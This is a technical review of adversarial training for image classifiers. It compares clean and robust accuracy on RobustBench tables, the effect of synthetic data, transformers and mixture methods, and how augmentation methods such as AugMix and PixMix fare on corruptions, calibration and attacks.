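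The most robust models lose less clean accuracy than the others. The ten models with the highest AutoAttack scores in each table average 5.85 points below the best standard model on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ bound, 5.70 with the ℓ2 bound, 21.21 on CIFAR-100 and 13.06 on ImageNet. The gap has also narrowed over time on ImageNet. Robust models published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.56%, 25 points below the best standard model of that year. Those published in 2024 had a mean of 77.35%, and the gap was under 14 points.

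### How well the comparison holds up

Bunzel found a standard accuracy to compare against for 184 of the 186 models, but 94 of these figures, all on CIFAR data, are proxies taken from a related network. Many of the strongest entries use a WideResNet-70-16, a network with about 70 layers, each 16 times the basic width. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for it and used the 95.34% of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. This proxy probably makes the gap look too small on CIFAR-10, because *VanillaBench* uses a higher figure, 96.00%, for the WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than the WideResNet-70-16. In the ℓ2 table, three robust models with the WideResNet-70-16 appear to beat standard training, by up to 0.40 points.

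On CIFAR-100, the proxy has the opposite effect because of what looks like a mistake. *VanillaBench* lists a model with 75.13% clean accuracy as 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a reference of 95.34%. That is the WideResNet-40-8's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a much easier data set. The largest same-architecture gap in the CIFAR-100 table, 34.48 points, fits the same reference. Nine of the 38 CIFAR-100 entries contain a WideResNet-70-16. Comparing all nine with the WideResNet-28-10's CIFAR-100 accuracy, 80.75%, would reduce the mean gap from 17.47 points to about 14.0. This is a better estimate, since the ten direct matches give 13.96.

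Using only direct matches changes the gap little elsewhere. The gaps are then 7.92 and 4.04 points in the two CIFAR-10 tables, and all 30 ImageNet matches count as direct. But even with a direct match, the gap depends on the standard model's training. RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10 has 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.2 points less than the figure in *VanillaBench*.

Comparing robust models with the best standard models gives a larger loss, but the comparison is often unfair. The 91.00% on ImageNet comes from CoCa, a 2022 foundation model for images and text that was trained on far more than the ImageNet training set. *VanillaBench* also has a comparison limited to models without extra data, but the limit doesn't change the best accuracy in any of the four tables. The labels on Papers with Code evidently don't reliably identify which models used extra data.

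About a quarter of the CIFAR entries with an ℓ∞ bound were trained on additional data, and others on synthetic images, which RobustBench doesn't count as extra data. The standard networks matched with these robust models mostly had neither, so the gap in clean accuracy could be larger with equal data, as it was in the self-training experiment on CIFAR-10.

Some of the prose in *VanillaBench* contradicts its tables, though these errors don't affect the averages. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but their mean is 87.49%. *VanillaBench* describes the gap as "universally negative" in its conclusion, although the tables contain small positive values. It also attributes the smallest gap on ImageNet to a single convolutional network, but the number matches only MixedNUTS, a mixture of two classifiers.

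The averages include some failed defences. Four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models have less than 2% robust accuracy, though leaving them out would lower mean clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points. In all four tables, the model that *VanillaBench* ranks as most robust uses MeanSparse, whose AutoAttack scores overstate its robustness. This barely affects the gap because MeanSparse hardly changes clean accuracy.

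### Clean and robust accuracy have risen together

On public leaderboards, more robust models tend to have higher clean accuracy, so robustness does not always reduce it. On CIFAR-100, for example, RobustBench lists a 2020 model with 53.83% clean and 18.95% robust accuracy, and a 2023 model that is more than 20 points higher on both, at 75.22% and 42.66%.

The table below gives the best known robust accuracy of each current leader. The figures for ImageNet and the ℓ2 bound come from the model list that Croce and colleagues maintain.

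| RobustBench table | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to best standard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | −5.82 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% | −3.96 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | −20.86 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | Swin-L (a transformer) | 78.62% | 59.68% | −12.38 |

These leaders date from 2023 and 2024, and at least one later model beats the CIFAR leaders on both measures.

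Clean and robust accuracy can both rise on a leaderboard as models and training sets grow, even if giving up some robustness would still raise clean accuracy for any given model size and training set. The 2020 model on CIFAR-100 is a small network trained on the standard 50,000 images, while the 2023 model is far larger and trained on 50 million synthetic images as well.

### Synthetic images

The synthetic images come from a diffusion model, a network that generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce millions of new images of frogs, ships and trucks for the classifier to train on. The extra images help because adversarial training fits the original 50,000 images closely but generalises poorly from them.

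RobustBench has several entries with the same WideResNet-70-16 and different extra images.

| Extra training images | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| Real images (2020) | 91.10% | 65.87% | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 88.54% | 64.20% | 63.56% | 34.64% |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% | no entry | no entry |
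| 50 million synthetic, better generator (2023) | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.66% |

Clean accuracy rose by 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100 between the first and last rows. Other training settings also changed, so the images may not account for the whole gain. Image quality seems to matter more than quantity, since 100 million older images gave almost the same clean accuracy as one million.

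In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test. They trained the same transformer on CIFAR-10 several times, changing only the share of generated images.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
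| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Even a small share of generated images raised clean accuracy by almost 12 points, and training without any real images worked nearly as well as the best mixture. Comparing against the first row probably exaggerates the benefit, because Wu and colleagues kept the final version of each network instead of stopping early. This left the network trained without generated images most vulnerable to robust overfitting.

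### Larger networks and transformers

Larger networks help most when there are enough training images. A 2020 project listed on RobustBench trained networks of several sizes on CIFAR-10. Without extra images, going from a WideResNet-34-20 to a WideResNet-70-16 lowered clean accuracy from 85.64% to 85.29% and raised robust accuracy by only 0.3 points. With extra images, going from a WideResNet-28-10 to a WideResNet-70-16 raised clean accuracy from 89.48% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 62.76% to 65.87%.

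On ImageNet, which has many more images, larger networks do better even without added images. Croce and colleagues list three networks from another 2020 project whose clean and robust accuracies both rise with size: a ResNet-18 (52.92% clean, 25.32% robust), a ResNet-50 (64.02% and 34.96%) and a ResNet-50 of double width (68.46% and 38.14%). The robust ResNet-50 of ordinary width is still 12.5 points less accurate on clean images than the standard ResNet-50 on the list.

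Newer architectures have raised the ImageNet scores further. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) reached 56.3% robust accuracy with large models by changing both the architecture and the training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) trained a model with one billion weights on one billion images. The model reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 11 points above the leader in the table.

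On small data sets, researchers often start from a transformer pretrained on a larger collection, so that it doesn't have to learn to recognise objects from scratch during adversarial training. The pretrained transformer that Wang, Ding and Wang adapted to CIFAR-10 in 2026 still lost 11 points of clean accuracy.

Transformers did much better with 50 million synthetic images. Wu and colleagues' largest has 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. It beats RobustBench's leaders on both measures but isn't on the leaderboard. Its clean accuracy is 3.7 points below the best standard model's on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 points below on CIFAR-100. It has higher clean accuracy than RobustBench's standard WideResNet-28-10, though that network was trained without synthetic images. Wu and colleagues don't report a standard version of their transformer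 trained on the same images, so it isn't known how much clean accuracy robust training loses when the data is equal.

Their tests also suggest that poor training settings cause part of the usual loss in clean accuracy. They used TRADES with different weights on robustness. Raising the weight from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%, and robust accuracy also fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%. In the 2019 TRADES experiments, a similar increase had raised robust accuracy by several points. The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, mattered even more. A smaller transformer reached 75.06% clean accuracy with the optimiser usually used for WideResNets, and 94.35% with a newer one.

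### Mixing a robust and a standard classifier

Another approach combines the outputs of a standard classifier and a robust one, which can correct mistakes the robust one makes on clean images. Suppose the combination is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.6 for the robust classifier and 0.4 for the standard one. On a clean photograph of a frog, the standard classifier gives "frog" 99%, while the robust one gives "toad" 60% and "frog" 30%. The average gives "frog" 58% and "toad" 36%, so the combined classifier labels the photograph correctly.

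Now an attacker alters the photograph so that the standard classifier gives "toad" 99%. If the robust classifier still gives "frog" 85% and "toad" 10%, the mixture gives "frog" 51% and "toad" 46%. If the robust classifier gives "frog" only 70% and "toad" 20%, the mixture is wrong. The mixture therefore works only when the robust classifier is more confident in its correct answers under attack than in its mistakes on clean images.

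MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, combines the two outputs nonlinearly and needs no further training. Its CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, which is 7.9 points higher on clean accuracy and 0.9 points lower on robust accuracy than the leading single network. On ImageNet, MixedNUTS has 81.48% clean and 58.50% robust accuracy, compared with 78.92% and 59.56% for a robust Swin-L alone. Adaptive Smoothing, an older mixture, has higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, at 85.21%, but only 38.72% robust accuracy.

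These are good trade-offs for a user who cares mostly about clean images, and the MixedNUTS scores come from an attack adapted to the method. However, the method has to run two large networks on every image. The robust network is no more accurate than before, so the result doesn't show that adversarial training now sacrifices less clean accuracy.

### Robust Alignment and other methods of 2026

*Robust Alignment*, by Wang and colleagues, changes the training method without adding images. It weakens the attack on images near the decision boundary and adds a consistency term to the loss. The training program makes two randomly transformed copies of an image, attacks both, and blends the attacked copies, for example in a ratio of 30 to 70. The consistency term penalizes any difference between the network's output on this blend and the same blend of its outputs on the two unattacked copies. This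 encourages the output to change gradually as the image changes.

| Network and data | PGD training, clean | PGD training, AutoAttack | Robust Alignment, clean | Robust Alignment, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.92% | 46.74% | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 87.49% | 50.96% | 87.54% | 51.76% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.56% | 25.02% | 58.53% | 25.65% |
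| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 59.95% | 27.27% | 59.89% | 27.81% |

Robust Alignment raised both clean and robust accuracy for the ResNet-18, but it hardly changed the larger network's clean accuracy. An earlier consistency method had already achieved most of the ResNet-18's gain, reaching 83.42% clean and 47.72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* reports 93.02% clean accuracy for a ResNet-18 with standard training on the same dataset, so Robust Alignment recovers less than one of the ten percentage points lost to adversarial training.

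A stronger version of Robust Alignment, built on another recent method, reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% under AutoAttack with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of the same small network. A RobustBench entry that used PreActResNet-18 and 100 million synthetic images reached 87.35% and 58.50%. So far, extra images have raised accuracy more than changes to the loss have, although researchers could combine the two.

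Papers on later methods report similar or larger gains. *ExGrad* (October 2026) improves on adversarial weight perturbation, a method that perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. On CIFAR-100, it gained 3.84 points of clean accuracy and 1.75 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With a higher value of its main setting, its robust accuracy was still higher than the older method's but its clean accuracy was lower, so the trade-off remained.

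*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied how often clean images appear in training. Doubling their weight raised a WideResNet-28-10's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.19% to 94.56% and lowered its accuracy under attack at 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%, but it raised both accuracies for a ResNet-18.

*DIGN* (November 2026) uses noise to adapt existing robust networks. Its WideResNet-28-10 has 82.09% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 75.68% under AutoAttack. That robust accuracy is higher than the leaderboard's best, although the network is much smaller and has much lower clean accuracy than the leaderboard's top model. Because noise can mask gradients, the result needs to hold up against an attack designed for the method before it counts as a record.

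### How unevenly the loss falls across classes

An average loss of clean accuracy can hide much larger losses in some classes. Amerehi and Healy (2025), in *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, measured the error for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They trained a standard ResNet-50 for ten more epochs against ten-step PGD with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03. That is nearly twice the usual radius for ImageNet, so the loss should be larger than on the leaderboard.

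Mean clean error rose from 20.87% to 32.17%, and the standard deviation across classes rose from 15.65 to 17.78 points. Some of this spread is chance, because each class has only 50 validation images. Removing an estimate of the chance part leaves an increase from about 14.7 to 16.7 points, so the increase appears real. The spread also grew, from 12.78 to 15.24 points, when Amerehi and Healy used corrected labels, so labelling mistakes don't explain it.

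Although the standard deviation of error across classes rose in percentage points, it fell relative to the mean error, from 75% of the mean before adversarial training to 55% after it.

Under a 40-step PGD attack, the standard network had a mean error of 94.06%, with a spread of 4.71 points across classes. The adversarially trained network had a lower mean error of 70.32% but a wider spread of 15.77 points, so some classes gained far more protection than others.

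Amerehi and Healy reduced the inequality in clean error by extending the labels so that the network had to identify the transformation applied to the image, with a weight of 0.03, as well as the object's class. Mean clean error fell to 26.69% and the spread to 16.76 points. They also report that error under attack fell to 32.70%, which would give a ResNet-50 67.3% robust accuracy. RobustBench's ImageNet leader, a much larger network, has 59.68% against perturbations about half as large. They tested only with PGD, so gradient masking is a likely explanation for the robust accuracy, but it would not affect the improvement on clean images.

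## Comparisons with augmentation methods at a fixed training radius

RobustBench's tables of adversarially trained models list accuracy on clean and attacked images, but not accuracy under corruptions such as noise and fog, the stability of predictions, or how closely confidence matches accuracy. Augmentation methods aim to improve these properties without adversarial training. The papers that introduced two such methods, AugMix (2019) and PixMix (2021), also measured these properties in adversarially trained networks, but tested only one version of adversarial training for each norm.

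### How the augmentation methods alter a picture

Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image takes up. AutoAugment searches for combinations of standard image operations that give the highest accuracy on held-out images.

AugMix needs no search. For each training picture, it works as follows:

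1. Choose between one and three operations at random, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels, and apply them in turn to a copy of the picture.
2. Do the same with two more copies, which gives three altered pictures.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to 1 and average the altered pictures with those weights.
4. Draw another random weight between 0 and 1 and blend the average with the original.

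Suppose a pixel value is 120 in the original image and 40, 60 and 200 in three altered copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average of the copies is 78. A blend of one quarter original and three quarters average gives 88.5, a change of 31.5 levels from the original. Adversarial training at 8/255 allows a change of at most eight levels. A long chain of operations soon makes a picture unrecognisable, so the original is blended in to keep the result close to it.

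Hendrycks and colleagues excluded operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as noise, blur, and changes in brightness and contrast. Complete separation is difficult, though. *Label Augmentation for Neural Networks Robustness* (Amerehi and Healy, 2024) cites earlier findings that reducing the colour levels resembles JPEG compression, and that shearing and shifting resemble blur.

AugMix also changes the loss. The network processes the original picture and two AugMix versions of it, and returns three sets of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. If *M* is their average, the loss is

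$$L(p_0,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big),\qquad \mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{M_i}.$$

The term multiplied by λ is AugMix's consistency loss, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the three sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. If the network gives "frog" 90%, 70% and 50% on the three versions and "toad" the rest, the average for "frog" is 70% and the divergence is about 0.068. The correct label affects only the loss on the original picture, so the consistency loss is low whenever the three predictions agree, even if they are all wrong. TRADES also penalizes disagreement, but it uses the worst change it can find in a small ball, while AugMix draws two much larger changes at random.

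PixMix mixes training pictures with images that have nothing to do with the classes. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular parts of a trained network. The method has three steps:

1. With a probability of one half, apply a standard operation to the training picture.
2. Choose a number of mixing rounds at random, from zero to four.
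3. In each round, combine the current picture with either a fractal or feature visualisation, or a freshly altered copy of the original, by weighted addition or multiplication.

PixMix keeps each image's label and trains with ordinary cross-entropy, without a consistency loss. It leaves about one image in ten unaltered, because it has a 20% chance of skipping the mixing rounds and a 50% chance of skipping the initial operation, and an image is unaltered only when both are skipped. Mixing in unrelated images helps most with calibration. When Hendrycks and colleagues mixed CIFAR-100 images only with altered copies of themselves, error on corrupted images rose from 30.5% to 34.1%, and calibration error on those images rose from 8.1% to 15.5%.

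### AugMix and adversarial training on CIFAR-10

In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained four kinds of network with each method. The table gives the averages as percentages, and lower is better. Calibration error is RMS.

| Measure | Standard training | Adversarial training | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 5.4 | 17.3 | 5.1 |
| Error on corrupted images | 29.0 | 27.2 | 12.5 |
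| Flip probability | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Calibration error, clean images | 5.7 | 11.0 | 3.6 |
| Calibration error, corrupted images | 23.0 | 11.9 | 8.5 |

AugMix has the best score on every measure, but none of these measures involves an attack. Adversarial training more than tripled the error on clean images and slightly reduced it on corrupted ones, compared with standard training. The standard networks gave about 25% fewer correct answers on corrupted images than on clean ones, the adversarially trained networks 12% fewer, and the AugMix networks 8% fewer. So adversarial training made networks less sensitive to corruption, but their low clean accuracy offset most of that benefit.

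That small advantage is also unreliable. On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training lowered the error of all four networks by 0.5 to 3.1 points. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised the error of two of the four networks and lowered the average only from 55.6% to 55.2%, while AugMix lowered the average to 38.3%.

The improvement in steadiness is much clearer. Adversarial training reduced the flip probability of every network, and only AugMix had a lower average. The average was 2.2% for adversarial training, compared with 3.6% for Mixup, 4.3% for AutoAugment and 5.2% for CutMix.

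Corrupting the images quadrupled the standard networks' calibration error but raised the adversarially trained networks' error by less than one percentage point. The adversarially trained networks were worse calibrated than the standard ones on clean images and much better calibrated on corrupted ones. Mixup showed the same pattern, with a calibration error of 13.9% on clean images and 11.4% on corrupted ones, so poor calibration on clean images is not unique to adversarial training.

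Most of AugMix's advantage comes from the variety of its operations. With one wide network, a single random chain of operations lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 26.9% to 17.0%. Mixing several chains lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency loss lowered it to 11.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not state the training radius, but it is probably 8/255. They cite the method of Mądry and colleagues, and the clean errors of 15% to 19% are consistent with PGD training at that radius on networks of moderate size. They did not test adversarial training on ImageNet, and noted that few researchers had managed to train robust models on it.

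### PixMix and adversarial training on ImageNet

Hendrycks and colleagues begin the PixMix paper by claiming that adversarial training improves robustness to attacks but "sharply degrades other classifier performance metrics". The main tables contain no adversarially trained network, but an appendix includes two ResNet-50s, one trained with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 and the other with an ℓ2 bound of unstated size.

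The table below includes three further tests. One uses ten additional corruptions, such as plasma patterns and checkerboards. Another uses renditions of the ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons and toys. The third, anomaly detection, measures how well the network's output separates familiar classes from unfamiliar inputs, which include textures, house numbers and noise. Its score, AUROC, is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen anomaly as more anomalous than a randomly chosen familiar image. Guessing gives 50%. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for every other row.

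| Measure (%) | Standard | ℓ∞ training | ℓ2 training | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 23.9 | 45.5 | 37.2 | 22.6 |
| mCE | 78.2 | 92.6 | 85.5 | 65.8 |
| Error, additional corruptions | 61.0 | 68.0 | 64.9 | 44.3 |
| Error, renditions | 63.8 | 65.2 | 63.0 | 60.1 |
| mFR | 58.0 | 38.5 | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| RMS calibration error, clean images | 5.6 | 15.5 | 11.3 | 3.6 |
| RMS calibration error, ImageNet-C | 12.0 | 10.2 | 9.7 | 6.3 |
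| RMS calibration error, additional corruptions | 20.7 | 15.1 | 16.6 | 5.8 |
| RMS calibration error, renditions | 19.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Anomaly detection (AUROC) | 79.7 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 85.7 |

The claim holds for accuracy on clean and corrupted images. ℓ∞ training nearly doubled the clean error, and both adversarially trained networks made more mistakes than the standard one on both sets of corruptions. On renditions, both performed close to the standard network, and ℓ2 training did slightly better.

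The claim is wrong about how steady predictions are between frames. Both kinds of adversarial training lowered the flip rate far more than PixMix did, and ℓ2 training halved it. A related score, based on the five most likely classes instead of only the top one, fell from 78.4 to 41.5 with ℓ∞ training, 34.8 with ℓ2 training and 69.1 with PixMix.

The appendix's own figures also contradict its description of PixMix as the steadiest method once noise is left out. On the eight types of change other than noise, the average flip rate was 35.6% for ℓ∞ training and 29.8% for ℓ2 training. Even if the PixMix network had flipped as often as AlexNet on both types of noise, its overall rate of 51.1% means it would have averaged 38.9% on the other eight, more than either.

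The effect of adversarial training on the steadiness of predictions varied widely with the type of change. When snow gradually covered an image, the flip rate was 63% for the standard network, 15% for the ℓ∞ network and 14% for the ℓ2 network. When images slid sideways, the rates were 44%, 20% and 13%, in the same order. But when images grew brighter, both adversarially trained networks were less steady than the standard one, with flip rates of 80% for ℓ∞ and 64% for ℓ2, compared with 62%.

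Adversarial training worsened calibration on clean images and improved it on every set of shifted images, as it had on CIFAR-10. PixMix was better calibrated than both adversarially trained networks on clean and corrupted images, but slightly worse on renditions. Someone who had to rely on a network's confidence on shifted images would have had reason to prefer either adversarially trained network to the standard one, despite its lower accuracy.

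ℓ∞ training also lowered the anomaly score by almost ten points, while ℓ2 training lowered it by less than one. Mixup scored 72.2%, well below the ℓ2 network, so some augmentation methods do more harm here than some forms of adversarial training.

### Attacks on networks trained with augmentation

The comparisons above leave out attacks. For CIFAR, Hendrycks and colleagues also ran a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The networks misclassified most images, even though this radius is a quarter of the usual one.

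| Training | CIFAR-10 error under attack | CIFAR-100 error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.3% | 96.8% |
| Mixup | 93.3% | 97.4% |
| CutMix | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| AutoAugment | 95.1% | 98.1% |
| AugMix | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| PixMix | 82.1% | 92.9% |

PixMix lists resistance to attacks among the measures it improves. On CIFAR-10 it lowers the error rate under a mild attack by about nine points, but the network still gets 82% of images wrong, so it is not robust in any useful sense. Mixup, CutMix and AutoAugment slightly increased the error rate. On ImageNet, the accuracy of every method tested fell to zero at the same radius.

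None of the CIFAR tables includes an adversarially trained network for comparison. The wide, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 54.2% of images under a 20-step PGD attack with four times the radius. AugMix and PixMix are therefore no substitute for adversarial training where attacks are a concern, even though they do better on fog and blur.

### How fair the comparisons are

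The main weakness is the choice of radius. For ImageNet, Hendrycks and colleagues trained the ℓ∞ network at 8/255, twice the radius that RobustBench uses for that data set. A robust ResNet-50 on the leaderboard has a clean error of 36.0%, more than nine points below the 45.5% in the PixMix appendix. The results also depend heavily on the attack used in training, since the ℓ2 network did better than the ℓ∞ network on clean images and on seven of the nine other measures in the table. Because each norm was tested at only one radius, the results don't show whether a smaller radius would have kept most of the steadiness and lost less accuracy.

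Augmentation methods received more tuning than adversarial training. Hendrycks and colleagues tried nine combinations of PixMix's two main settings on CIFAR-100 and found that the error on corrupted images stayed between 30.5% and 31.6%. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues tried 30 settings of a competing method that adds patches of noise to ImageNet images. Comparing a method near its best setting with one at an arbitrary setting favours the tuned method, even if unintentionally.

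In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues ran AugMix without its consistency loss because that loss needs at least three times as much memory per batch. This puts AugMix at a disadvantage. On ImageNet, the version without the loss lowered the flip rate only from 58.0% to 52.7%, while the complete method lowered it from 57.2% to 37.4% in the original AugMix paper, with a clean error of 22.4%. The complete method is about as steady as the ℓ∞ network and makes half as many mistakes on clean images, although the ℓ2 network is still steadier.

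The consistency loss may not explain the whole difference. The original AugMix network trained from scratch for 180 epochs, whereas the one in the PixMix paper started from a trained network and continued for 90. On CIFAR-10, AugMix without the loss had a flip probability of 1.7%, almost the same as the full method's average of 1.6%, though the two figures come from different networks. Still, readers who see only the PixMix tables will overestimate adversarial training's lead in steadiness.

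### Later augmentation methods

Methods since PixMix have lowered corruption error further, but the papers often leave out adversarial training. *IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) combines three kinds of alteration. Some change the whole picture, some replace or mix a patch of it, and some mix all its pixels with a fractal. Like AugMix, it averages three separately altered copies and then blends the result with the original.

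On ImageNet, IPMix had a clean error of 22.2%, an mCE of 63.0% and a flip rate of 48.5%, compared with 22.4%, 65.4% and 50.8% for PixMix. On CIFAR-10-C, IPMix averaged 8.2% error over four networks, compared with 9.1% for PixMix, 10.0% for AugMix and 25.8% for standard training. IPMix added about 16% to the training time of a ResNet-18, far less than ten-step PGD adds.

The tables in *IPMix* contain no adversarially trained network. The flip rate of 48.5% is still well above the 38.5% and 29.2% in the PixMix appendix. Resistance to attack is also still poor. Under 20-step PGD at 2/255, the four IPMix networks misclassified an average of 81% of CIFAR-10 images, with a range of 74.4% to 93.2%. The choice of network affected this error rate more than the choice between IPMix and PixMix.

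One of Huang and colleagues' experiments suggests that resistance to corruption and resistance to attack can pull in opposite directions. Leaving out the operations on the whole picture raised the error on CIFAR-100-C from 28.6% to 34%, but lowered the error under attack from 89.4% to 87.8%. (The table that reports this has the headings for flips and attacks the wrong way round, as a comparison with the full results makes clear.)

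Augmentation can also do harm. When Huang and colleagues applied AugMix, Mixup and CutMix one after another on CIFAR-100, clean error rose from 21.3% to 23.4%, calibration error rose from 14.6% to 25.6%, and the benefit on corrupted images disappeared. AugMix alone had lowered clean error, calibration error and error on corrupted images.

Low corruption error does not guarantee good calibration either. *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that NoisyMix, a method that combines mixing with noise, had an ECE of 20.76% on CIFAR-10-C. Adding training for the worst case over a range of data distributions reduced the ECE to 7.77% but raised accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.25 points. The comparison does not include a PGD-trained network.

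### Later comparisons that include PGD training

Amerehi and Healy compared ten-step PGD training with Mixup, AugMix and AutoAugment on CIFAR-10, using five networks. They found that PGD training reduced accuracy much more than the AugMix paper had reported.

| Measure | Standard | AugMix | AutoAugment | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 12.0% | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.9% |
| Error on corrupted images | 24.9% | 19.4% | 21.1% | 37.1% |
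| ECE | 6.2% | 5.1% | 3.5% | 15.8% |

The training radius was 0.3, or about 76 levels out of 255. That is the usual radius for handwritten digits but almost ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so the results are weak evidence about adversarial training as most researchers practise it.

There are also signs that the attack did not work properly. Under 40-step PGD at a radius of 0.03, their standard networks still classified 24% of images correctly, compared with 1% to 4% for those of Mądry and colleagues at about the same radius. The PGD-trained ResNet's error under FGSM fell from 47.8% to 32.8% when the attack radius grew from 0.03 to 0.3, although a larger radius should increase error. If the attack used in training had the same faults, even the nominal radius may not describe what the networks learned to resist.

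In *From Snow to Rain* (January 2026), Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues trained a small network on 19,610 clear images of traffic signs in 14 classes. They tested it on signs in snow and rain at five severities and averaged the results over five training runs. Their PGD training used a more common ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, with ten steps and a step size of 0.01. They modified the standard method by adding the loss on the clean images to the loss on the adversarial ones.

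They also tested methods that use a generator, a network trained to add realistic snow or rain to a picture. In one method, the generator adds a random amount and pattern of bad weather. In another, PGD adjusts the generator's inputs to find the weather that most raises the classifier's loss. The second method is still adversarial training, but the attacker controls the weather instead of individual pixel values. The table gives the results in the heaviest rain, for generators set to the highest severity.

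| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.9% | over 30% |
| PGD on pixels | 54.0% | over 30% |
| AugMix without its consistency loss | 29.7% | 54.6% |
| Random generated rain | 59.2% | 20–22% |
| Worst-case generated rain | 62.8% | 20.6% |

PGD training on pixels gave no protection against heavy rain and left accuracy almost four points below that of standard training. It also did not improve calibration much, although it did in the experiments on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. It did well in mild snow, with 96.6% accuracy and an ECE of 4.7%, but in the heaviest snow both it and standard training had accuracy below 70%.

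AugMix did far worse than PGD training in heavy rain, although it did better on CIFAR. In the heaviest snow, its accuracy was about 55%. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues had again left out the consistency loss, but AugMix without it still halved the error of standard training on CIFAR-10-C, so the omission is unlikely to explain such a large drop. An augmentation method that works well on small photographs of animals and vehicles may not work well on traffic signs.

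The methods with a generator had an advantage that the rules of ImageNet-C are meant to prevent, since the generator had already learned what snow and rain look like. Their results still help separate the effect of the kind of change used in adversarial training from the effect of searching for the worst case. With the generator set to a lower severity, training on random rain gave 66.1% accuracy in the heaviest rain, and training on worst-case rain gave 70.2%. About two thirds of the gain over standard training came from training on rain, and the search for the worst case added the rest. In snow, the search made no significant difference.

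Martínez-Martínez and colleagues acknowledge that the study covers one data set, two corruptions and a network with only two convolutional layers. It gives a reason not to assume that the CIFAR and ImageNet rankings hold everywhere, but it is too narrow to replace them.

### Large collections of models

Two studies avoid some of these problems by testing many existing ResNet-50s in the same way. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) collected 48 networks trained on ImageNet with no outside data. Some were PGD-trained with ℓ∞ or ℓ2 bounds of various sizes, and others were trained with augmentation methods. They ran every test on one computer system with identical image processing, because they had found that some published results came from inconsistent processing and could not be compared.

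Scores on most benchmarks were positively correlated across the 48 networks, so a network that did well on clean images also tended to do well on corrupted images and sketches. Accuracy under a PGD attack, however, had no significant correlation with most of the other scores. Gavrikov and Keuper also found that some relationships differed in strength or even reversed direction among adversarially trained networks. Findings about augmentation methods may therefore not apply to adversarial training.

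Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, applied 21 anomaly detectors to 56 ResNet-50s, including networks trained with PGD, AugMix and PixMix. Averaged over detectors, anomaly detection improved with clean accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard network. Most of the networks below that level were adversarially trained, so the weak anomaly detection in the PixMix appendix seems to be a common result. Above 76.2%, detection declined slightly as accuracy rose, partly because of heavy use of Mixup or CutMix.

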